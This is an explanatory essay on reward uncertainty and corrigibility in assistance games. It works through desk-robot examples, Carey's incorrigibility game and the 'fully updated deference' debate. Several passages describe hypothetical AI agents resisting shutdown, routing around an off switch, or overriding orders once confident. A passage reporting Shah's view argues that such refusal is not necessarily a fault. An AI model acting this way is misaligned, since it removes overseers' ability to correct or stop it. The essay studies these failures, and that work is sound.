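A robot also becomes less obedient as it grows more certain of what a person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot treats each order as evidence about her preferences, then does what is best according to its estimate of them. If its model of her is right and it plans for the posterior mean, it gets at least as much reward on average as a robot that always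 obeys. As its estimate converges on her true preferences, it eventually follows only her optimal orders. In simulations, a more erratic person's orders were weaker evidence, so the robot's advantage took longer to appear, but it eventually became larger than with a less erratic person.

At the desk, suppose the owner orders the robot to keep the papers, and her orders are right 80% of the time. After two signals for junk, her order lowers $p$ from 0.941 to 0.80, and a mean-reward planner obeys. After three signals, her order lowers $p$ only from 0.985 to 0.941, so the robot disobeys and shreds the papers.

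The LessWrong page *updated deference* applies this to shutdown. To make an AI defer, designers could tell it that people know something about its goal that it does not, but the AI would do better to learn the goal by observing them and then stop deferring. Benavoli and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring and what happens when the person and the robot interact repeatedly.

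In simulations of the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how noisy a robot assumed a customer's reports about her own preferences to be. Overestimating the noise made the robot less sure than its evidence warranted. This gave it more reason to defer but lowered the value it produced for her, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### Information gain runs out

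At $p = 0.9$, the robot's choice depends on whether it expects to hear from the owner. The quantity to watch is therefore the expected information gain, which measures how far the next observation $o$ is likely to move the robot's beliefs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_{r} P(r \mid o)\,\log_2 \frac{P(r \mid o)}{P(r)}\right]$$

A robot that will hear from its owner tomorrow expects to gain 0.47 bits of information, which is all the uncertainty it has, while a robot that expects no news expects to gain none. An agent that keeps its options open only to learn stops doing so when this expected gain reaches zero, even if it is still very unsure about the reward.

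The value of information depends on both the information gain and the choice at hand. The table covers the same signals to the robot and shows what one more signal would bring if it were free.

| Signals for junk so far | $p$ | Expected information gain (bits) | Value to a mean-reward planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.278 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.182 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.065 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.018 | 0 |
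| 4 | 0.996 | 0.005 | 0 |

The robot learns most from a signal at $p = 0.5$, but a single signal would not change its decision to box the papers. After three signals, it would shred them regardless of the next one.

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that their agent's expected information gain must shrink towards zero if its prior has finite entropy. The agent, Inq, starts with a probability for every environment that a computer program could describe, and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. The expected total of its information gains cannot exceed the entropy of this prior, which measures its initial uncertainty. Cohen, Catt and Hutter write that a Bayesian agent's "uncertainty about on-policy observations goes to 0", meaning that it learns to predict what it will see while following its own policy.

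Their theorem is about unknown environments, but the same argument covers an unknown reward if the agent treats the owner's behaviour as part of its environment. At $p = 0.5$ the desk robot's belief has an entropy of one bit. However many signals it receives, on average at most 100 of them will offer a gain of 0.01 bits or more.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a bonus for information gain fades as the agent learns. The paper presents this as an advantage, because the agent explores early and then concentrates on its task. But if an agent's caution depends on information gain, the same fading weakens a safeguard.

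In ordinary reinforcement learning, losing caution may do little harm because the agent observes its rewards. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that such an agent's expected information gain can vanish only if it expects the same rewards under every remaining hypothesis, in which case its policy is optimal under all of them. An agent that can't observe its true reward lacks this protection. If the owner never finds out, the robot could shred papers for years without seeing anything that favours the hypothesis that shredding is harmful over the hypothesis that it is harmless.

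### Learning that stops too early

An agent can also stop learning before it knows which option is best. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) discusses a result that goes back to Rothschild in 1974. A gambler chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown odds, and values later winnings less than earlier ones. Even if she plays optimally, she may never find out which machine is better, because a few unlucky results can make the better machine seem not worth testing further. If she valued all winnings equally, the corresponding rule would lead to complete learning.

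When an agent can learn only by acting, risk aversion makes it more likely to stay uncertain and cautious. Suppose a new stack of the same kind arrives every day, the discount factor is 0.9, and the owner reveals whether the papers matter only after the robot has shredded some. If the papers are junk, shredding the first stack as a test earns a discounted total of 100. If they matter, the total is −4, because the robot loses 40 and boxes every later stack. Always boxing earns 40. A risk-neutral robot runs the test whenever $p$, the probability that the papers are junk, is above 0.42. A robot that plans for the worst 5% of its posterior runs it only when $p$ is above 0.971. If this second robot starts with $p = 0.9$, it boxes every stack, gets no evidence, and still has $p = 0.9$ a year later.

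Making the agent curious is a dangerous remedy. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in any computable environment has to keep trying everything. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that if no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, every event either happens or becomes permanently out of such an agent's reach. The event could be the agent's own destruction or the loss of the owner's papers. The proof covers Inq, which has this guarantee.

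The Mentee agent leaves exploration to a mentor and is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more by doing so. The probability that it defers falls to zero, as it does for Cohen's pessimistic agent, so a mentor who wanted to keep supervising it could not rely on being asked.

### Uncertainty that no evidence removes

Alice's robot can watch a million drives on her lawns and dirt paths without learning anything about lava, so its posterior for the lava weight stays equal to its prior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much remains unknown even about places the robot has seen. They assume that it has watched a Boltzmann-rational person for so long that it knows exactly how often she takes each action in each state. Her behaviour $\pi$ then fits every reward of the form

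$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. It stands for how much she values being in each state, which her choices between actions do not reveal. With 100 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so her behaviour supplies only 400 independent facts, and 100 numbers stay free.

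*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that if two rewards lead to the same behaviour, no method that uses only the behaviour can tell them apart. Researchers often pick one of the rewards by convention, which narrows the robot's posterior without adding evidence and so can remove caution that the robot still has reason for. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit to continuous states and actions, and finds that the reward is also undetermined in states the observed person never visits.

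Much of this ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the robot watched her, because all the rewards in the formula lead to the same behaviour there. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out the ambiguity left by several kinds of evidence, including demonstrations and comparisons. They find that most of it makes no difference to an agent that only needs an optimal policy in the same environment.

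A reward that fits Alice's behaviour in one environment can be wrong in another. Suppose a step in her hallway lands on dry floor or a wet patch with equal probability, and her behaviour shows that the step is worth 2 on average. Both outcomes could be worth 2, or the dry floor could be worth 12 and the wet patch −8. In a building where the same step always lands on a wet patch, the first reward values the step at 2 and the second values it at −8. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action has different effects in two environments, a reward that fits the evidence from the first perfectly can assign that action any value in the second. The proof requires rewards that depend on both where a step begins and where it ends.

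The robot can learn more from more varied evidence. Cao and colleagues prove that watching the person in two environments that differ enough in their transitions, or under two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in the robot's estimates can distort the result. Their proofs also show that the robot can't learn the reward of a state the person can't reach, so this evidence helps with lava only if she can reach it in at least one of the environments.

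Lasting uncertainty makes only some agents permanently cautious. On the earlier map, where the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, a planner that judges routes by the worst 5% of its posterior still takes the detour after any number of lava-free drives. A mean-reward planner never takes the detour, and a planner that values keeping its options open doesn't take it either if nobody can ever tell it about lava.

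Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much harm this kind of ignorance can do. They observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the evidence and plan as if it were true, without estimating how badly that could turn out. Like Regan and Boutilier, they instead pick the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, and they call that regret the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. If this regret is too large, the designer has to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

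On the lava map, the detour can lose up to 14 compared with the best route, because lava might be worth +10, while the route through the lava loses at most 6. The lowest worst-case expected loss is 4.2, which the robot gets by driving through the lava 70% of the time. If Alice tells it only that lava is not a treat, which rules out +10, that loss falls to 2.4 and the robot drives through 40% of the time. So a robot that minimizes its largest expected loss can take the risk even if it stays uncertain, because it counts missed rewards as losses.

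### A penalty that stays the same

A fixed side-effect penalty does not depend on $p$, so with relative reachability and $\lambda = 10$ the robot boxes the papers in every row of the first table. Boxing protects the owner when the signals are misleading, but after four signals for junk, boxing a stack is worth 5.8 less on average than shredding it, or about 580 less over a hundred stacks. If she wants the robot to shred the stacks, she has to change $\lambda$ herself.

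A designer can make the penalty fade by using the rewards in the robot's posterior as the auxiliary rewards. The robot then protects fewer options as the posterior narrows, and its caution weakens as it does for an agent that expects to learn. Overman and Bayati's rule for language-model agents instead lowers $\lambda$ a little after every harmless action. At the desk, a long run of junk would lower the penalty until the robot started shredding, and the first stack that mattered could arrive when $\lambda$ was at its lowest.

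## Confidence in the wrong reward

A robot that stops asking questions because it has learned what its owner wants does little harm. But a robot's confidence shows only how strongly the evidence favours one reward over the others it considers, given its assumptions about where the evidence comes from. If those assumptions are wrong, the robot still becomes less cautious, even though it may have settled on the wrong reward.

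The robot at the desk went from $p = 0.5$ to 0.996 after four signals for junk because it treated them as independent. Suppose instead that four people told the robot the stack was old printouts, but all four were repeating one remark by a colleague of the owner. A single remark that is right 80% of the time justifies $p = 0.80$, however many people repeat it. At 0.80, shredding is worth 0 on average and boxing is worth 4. But the robot still treats the four reports as independent, so it estimates that shredding is worth 9.8 and shreds the papers.

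A robot that is 99.6% sure the papers don't matter shreds them even if it expects the owner's answer tomorrow or plans for the worst 5% of its posterior. With the right belief, boxing the papers and waiting would have been worth 8. A robot that could ask first would value the owner's answer at 0.17, when the answer is really worth 8.8. When it is this confident, the robot expects to destroy papers that matter in one case in 257, but it does so in one in five.

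Counting a remark four times is harmless if the remark favours boxing. If four people had repeated that the papers matter, $p$ would be 0.004 instead of 0.20, but the robot would box the papers either way.

### The nearest wrong hypothesis

A robot can also go wrong with good evidence if the true reward is not among those it considers. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that the whole stack of papers is junk or the whole stack matters. In fact the stack is mixed, and shredding it would destroy a few documents the owner needs. She recycles 60% of similar pages. The robot expects her to recycle 80% if the papers are junk and 20% if they matter, so neither hypothesis matches her behavior, but the junk hypothesis is closer.

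Each page she recycles multiplies the odds of junk by four, and each page she keeps divides them by four. After 100 pages the odds are about $4^{20}$, or a trillion to one. In general, let $q(o)$ be how often each observation $o$ really occurs. Each observation changes the log odds between two rewards $r$ and $r'$ by an average of

$$\sum_o q(o)\,\ln\frac{P(o \mid r)}{P(o \mid r')} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid r')\big) - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid r)\big)$$

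The posterior therefore settles on the reward whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from what happens, however large that divergence is. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another. Here the divergence is 0.10 for junk and 0.38 for papers that matter, so the posterior settles on junk. But if the papers were junk, the owner should have recycled about 80 of the 100 pages, give or take 4, and she recycled 60. A robot could detect that something was wrong by checking for this mismatch, but the update doesn't include such a check.

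The nearest hypothesis is the one that best predicts behaviour, but its reward may still be far from the true one. Steinhardt and Evans attribute this to machine learning in general, which is good at predicting what it can observe but less useful for estimating quantities that nobody observes, such as a person's reward.

The model of the person can be wrong too. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* points out that researchers usually assume people are optimal, Boltzmann-rational or something similar, but the real link between preferences and behaviour is much more complex. The resulting errors may be systematic, in which case more data would not average them out.

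One such error is to treat a beginner as an expert. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before she finds that she likes thrillers. A system that assumes she already knows her taste would mistake her experiments for preferences. They first assume only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. Under this assumption, an observer can learn which choice is best by copying her latest one, but they prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards. The desk robot needs the sizes, because it has to know whether shredding the wrong papers loses 4 or 40. An observer can recover them under the stronger assumption that the learner is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimates and that these approach her true preferences quickly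 enough.

Even with the right model of a person, a robot may not correct a bad prior. If an action is best under both the true goal and a rival goal, seeing a perfectly rational person take it raises the odds of the true goal only by a fixed factor. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this leaves the robot short of certainty, which is why the robot in their block-building example stuck with the wrong shape.

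### Orders that fit no hypothesis

An order is very direct evidence of what a person wants, but a robot that considers too few hypotheses about the reward may ignore it. Milli and colleagues tested this in simulations of robots that take orders. Each round offered ten actions with random values on ten features, and the person's weights on those features were also random.

A robot whose model was missing features obeyed less often than it should have and could earn less than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot obey more often than one with the correct model. The robot with irrelevant features still earned more than the robot that always obeyed, and its advantage eventually reached the maximum possible.

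Missing features have this effect because the robot follows an order only if some reward it considers makes that action the best one. Suppose a coffee robot's reward is linear in one feature, the coffee's strength. The best cup is then always the strongest or the weakest available, so the robot never makes a medium one, however often its owner orders it. If the robot also had a feature for how far a cup is from her usual strength, it could consider a reward that makes the medium cup best, and so follow the order.

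A wrong estimate of the person's reliability, $\beta$, need not cause disobedience. The robot in these simulations had no prior and planned for the weights that made her orders most probable. A wrong $\beta$ multiplies all of those weights by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. For a robot that plans for the posterior mean, a wrong $\beta$ can change the best action, because $\beta$ also determines how far her orders outweigh the robot's prior.

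Milli and colleagues used the simpler robot to build a test for missing features. If its features are right, this robot will nearly always follow the first order it gets, since a single order usually fits some reward. They therefore had it obey ten orders, then check how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If it would have refused too many, it assumed that features were missing and obeyed from then on. The test improved the robot's performance when features were missing and left it unchanged when the features were right.

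### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a programmer's mistake in the reward formula itself. (CIRL is another name for assistance games, and a corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.) In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. For one robot in ten, the programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

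The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she orders, because that action looks better for either value of $\theta$. In 5% of games this loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so her average is negative however she plays. Adding an instruction to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that too. If the desk robot had +40 instead of −40, telling it that the papers matter would strengthen its preference for shredding them.

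The theorems about obedient robots still hold, but they assume that the robot has the correct posterior. Carey then tries several ways to repair the game:

| Change to the robot | Result |
|---|---|
| Programmers hard-code it to shut down when told | The human can earn 0.9 on average |
| Same, but it can avoid the place where shutdown works | The faulty robot goes around, and the game has a negative value again |
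| It gets a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even when it works properly, so the value is 0 |
| It gets the reward it would have expected at that point without a shutdown | Works if avoiding the button has a small cost, and fails if it brings a small gain |

The last repair is a simple form of utility indifference, which aims to make an agent neither seek nor resist shutdown. Carey suggests that a robot might gain slightly by using the shutdown button's parts for something else. Giving the robot exactly the same reward for shutting down as it would get by avoiding shutdown removes this incentive, but then its reward no longer determines what it does. If the human breaks every tie, the robot defers whenever it could shut down, and she loses the benefit of its autonomy.

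Carey also constructs a case that defeats the test for missing features. Suppose a robot can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. Each time the human chooses the better one, the robot records its own prediction as correct, so it passes the test and then performs the worse action forever. If the better action is shutting down, the robot ignores every instruction to do so.

### Fully updated deference

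The failures so far begin with a mistake, but an agent may also stop deferring because it has learned, or expects to learn, all it can. *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on the online reference site Arbital, sets out this argument, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its example, an AI believes that one of three utility functions is right and gives each a probability of one third. It begins to pursue the first, and its programmers reach for the off switch. The AI infers that the first is wrong and that the second and third are equally likely to be right.

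Suppose an AI does not know which of two goals is right, and could score 100 if it did. If it pursues a mixture of the two, it scores 50 whichever is right. If it shuts down, people will pursue what they want without it and score 70 whichever is right. Shutting down therefore scores higher than the mixture, even though people are less capable than the AI. This argument for relying on uncertainty depends on the possible goals being hard to combine. If the goals were to make paperclips and to make staples, a universe half full of each would probably score better on average than anything people would do.

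However, the AI can avoid being shut down, find out which of the two is right, and then pursue that one for a score of nearly 100, which beats the 70 from shutting down. It has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned which is right, if it can foresee that it will one day know enough to act alone.

Arbital considers giving the AI uncertainty about its goal that it can't resolve by watching people. But the AI defers only if it believes people's actions reflect the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal from their actions. If people's actions suited every goal the AI still considered possible equally well, it could probably find an action that suited all those goals better. If it could never learn from observation which goal was right, it would plan for the average of the possible goals, as a mean-reward planner does. The AI would also have a reason to stop its programmers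 from replacing its prior.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows a mild form of this with a correct model. The off-switch game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot has two possible actions. If the human tells it to shut off after the first proposal, it learns that this action is bad, but the other may still be good. So instead of shutting down, it does nothing for the rest of the round, not even the rejected action, and proposes the other action in the next. Adding a "wait" response restores obedience. The human can then reject one action without ending the game, so the robot has no reason to resist if she chooses shutdown instead.

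### Replies to the argument

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports Stuart Russell's reply to Yudkowsky. Russell thinks the AI in the example is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers gave it a prior that excluded the truth. If the prior excluded the exact truth but included a reward that would bring people 99.9% of what they want, the result would probably still be far better than people could manage alone. Russell adds that an AI would stay on to observe without permission only if it were sure that observing was harmless. If it were using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it would have a reason to ask first.

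Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. By then, under any rule anyone knows how to write, the AI's average reward would be far from what people value. A perfect rule would produce an AI that could safely run things itself, but people still couldn't correct it, so one missing line of code would be enough for them to lose control. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct.

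Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, argues that the example mixes this problem with a separate one. None of the AI's three utility functions is what people want, and no supporter of reward uncertainty would accept such a prior. If the right one were among the three, the AI would resist shutdown because it believed it could serve that goal better than people can. Shutting it down would then be bad for people by their own standards, unless the AI's belief was false, which is a mistake a more capable AI would be less likely to make. Vendrov allows that a capable AI could still have false beliefs, because of a bug or because competition favours AIs that act effectively over AIs that believe accurately. On this view, "fully updated deference" combines wrong priors with the difficulty of keeping beliefs accurate.

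One objection to Vendrov is that the AI's prior partly determines what it counts as a mistake. A more capable version of Carey's faulty robot would only be better at getting its imaginary reward of 54.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, draws a narrower conclusion from the argument. Many researchers doubt that anyone will find a method that learns human values correctly even from unlimited data, and they hope that a correctable AI would make such a method unnecessary. Christiano takes the argument to show that reward uncertainty can't remove the need for this method, because once the AI has the evidence, the outcome depends entirely on how it learns values from that evidence.

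Christiano thinks reward uncertainty could still help if that limit is far away. Russell suggested to him that cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that there would always be a good enough model of human values to act on. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a short period, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. But he doubts that uncertainty addresses the main danger, because people obviously don't want to be killed, so uncertainty about what they want is unlikely to be the reason an AI would kill everyone.

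Rohin Shah accepts that an agent in an assistance game might refuse to let people switch it off, and doesn't consider this a fault in itself. Similarly, a toddler in a rage may wish its parents dead, but parents who want what is best for the toddler would not grant that wish. Shah also doesn't object to an agent that ends up pursuing a fixed reward. People distrust fixed rewards because they expect to write them down wrongly, whereas this agent would take great care to learn the right one. If it had a billion years ahead of it, it should spend a thousand of them learning one fact about the reward if that fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling what it could achieve.

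Such an agent would be aligned without being correctable, but only if its designers had given it the right set of possible rewards and the right model of how people behave. Shah says nobody knows how to do this and the margin for error may be narrow. A slightly wrong model of people could produce a slightly wrong reward and still lead to catastrophe, and the danger is greater if people can't switch the agent off.

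### Broader hypotheses

If caution disappears because the robot has too few hypotheses, its designers can add more. Suppose the desk robot starts with a 10% credence that all the remarks it hears are copies of one. After four remarks pointing to junk, $p$ is 0.954 instead of 0.996. A mean-reward planner still shreds the papers, but the robot that expects an answer tomorrow and the one that plans for the worst 5% both box them. Further copies make the robot less sure. After eight remarks $p$ is 0.92, and after twenty it is 0.82, because twenty independent remarks would probably have included some that disagreed.

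A broader set also helps with the mixed stack. If the robot initially gives only a 1% probability to the hypothesis of a mixed stack with 60% recycling, that probability rises above 99.8% after 100 pages.

This works only for errors that the designer thought of. In the example, she had to suspect that people repeat one another. Vendrov suggests that a designer could in principle use a prior over every possible computer program, but building an agent that reasons with it may be impossible in practice. Carey similarly objects that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will use approximations, each of which may contain an error. Extra features also make the robot more obedient at first, so it follows more of the person's mistaken orders.

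In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that a robot should be able to represent a person's preferences as incomplete, meaning that she can't rank some options. Suppose the owner can't rank having a clear desk against keeping a stack of old letters. If the robot makes her choose, she may say "shred" on Monday and "box" on Tuesday. She then looks irrational, which gives the robot less reason to defer to her. A robot that uses a Boltzmann model may also conclude that she values the two options equally, so that any small advantage of shredding is enough for it to shred the letters. But if the robot accepts that she can't rank the options, it has no best action to choose, and its designers must decide what it does then.

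### Rules that don't depend on uncertainty

The same paper proposes a stricter rule for shutdown. If the value of obeying a shutdown instruction is simply added to the value of the task, a useful robot will often try to prevent or cause the button press. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make the value of shutting down depend on what the person has said, and rank her instruction strictly above any task reward. But a robot can't easily learn such a preference from examples of people's choices.

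The agent in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks all five of its goals in this way, from highest to lowest: wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. Waiting for approval scores +1 and acting without it scores −1. This score is weighted so heavily that no combination of the lower goals can make up the difference. In a single round, the agent therefore always waits, whatever it believes about the task and however unreliable it thinks the person is.

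In the desk example, this agent would ask before shredding even at $p = 0.996$, so the repeated remark would do no harm as long as the owner answered correctly. The proof that such an agent benefits people assumes that people block an action whenever stopping would be better given what they know. The owner therefore has to judge every stack herself, including the hundredth stack of obvious junk.

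The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. The paper bounds the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible when it has learned its five goals imperfectly. As stated, the theorem can apply only if the discount factor is below 1/9, because otherwise the lowest of the four safety goals can't have a large enough margin over the task. With a discount factor that low, the agent values a reward two steps away at no more than about 1% of an immediate one, and the bound on the chance of failure grows at least ninefold with each further step.

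Carey instead prefers a small shutdown module that programmers can check line by line, so that it works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't describe one. None of the repairs to the sign-error game reliably meets these conditions.
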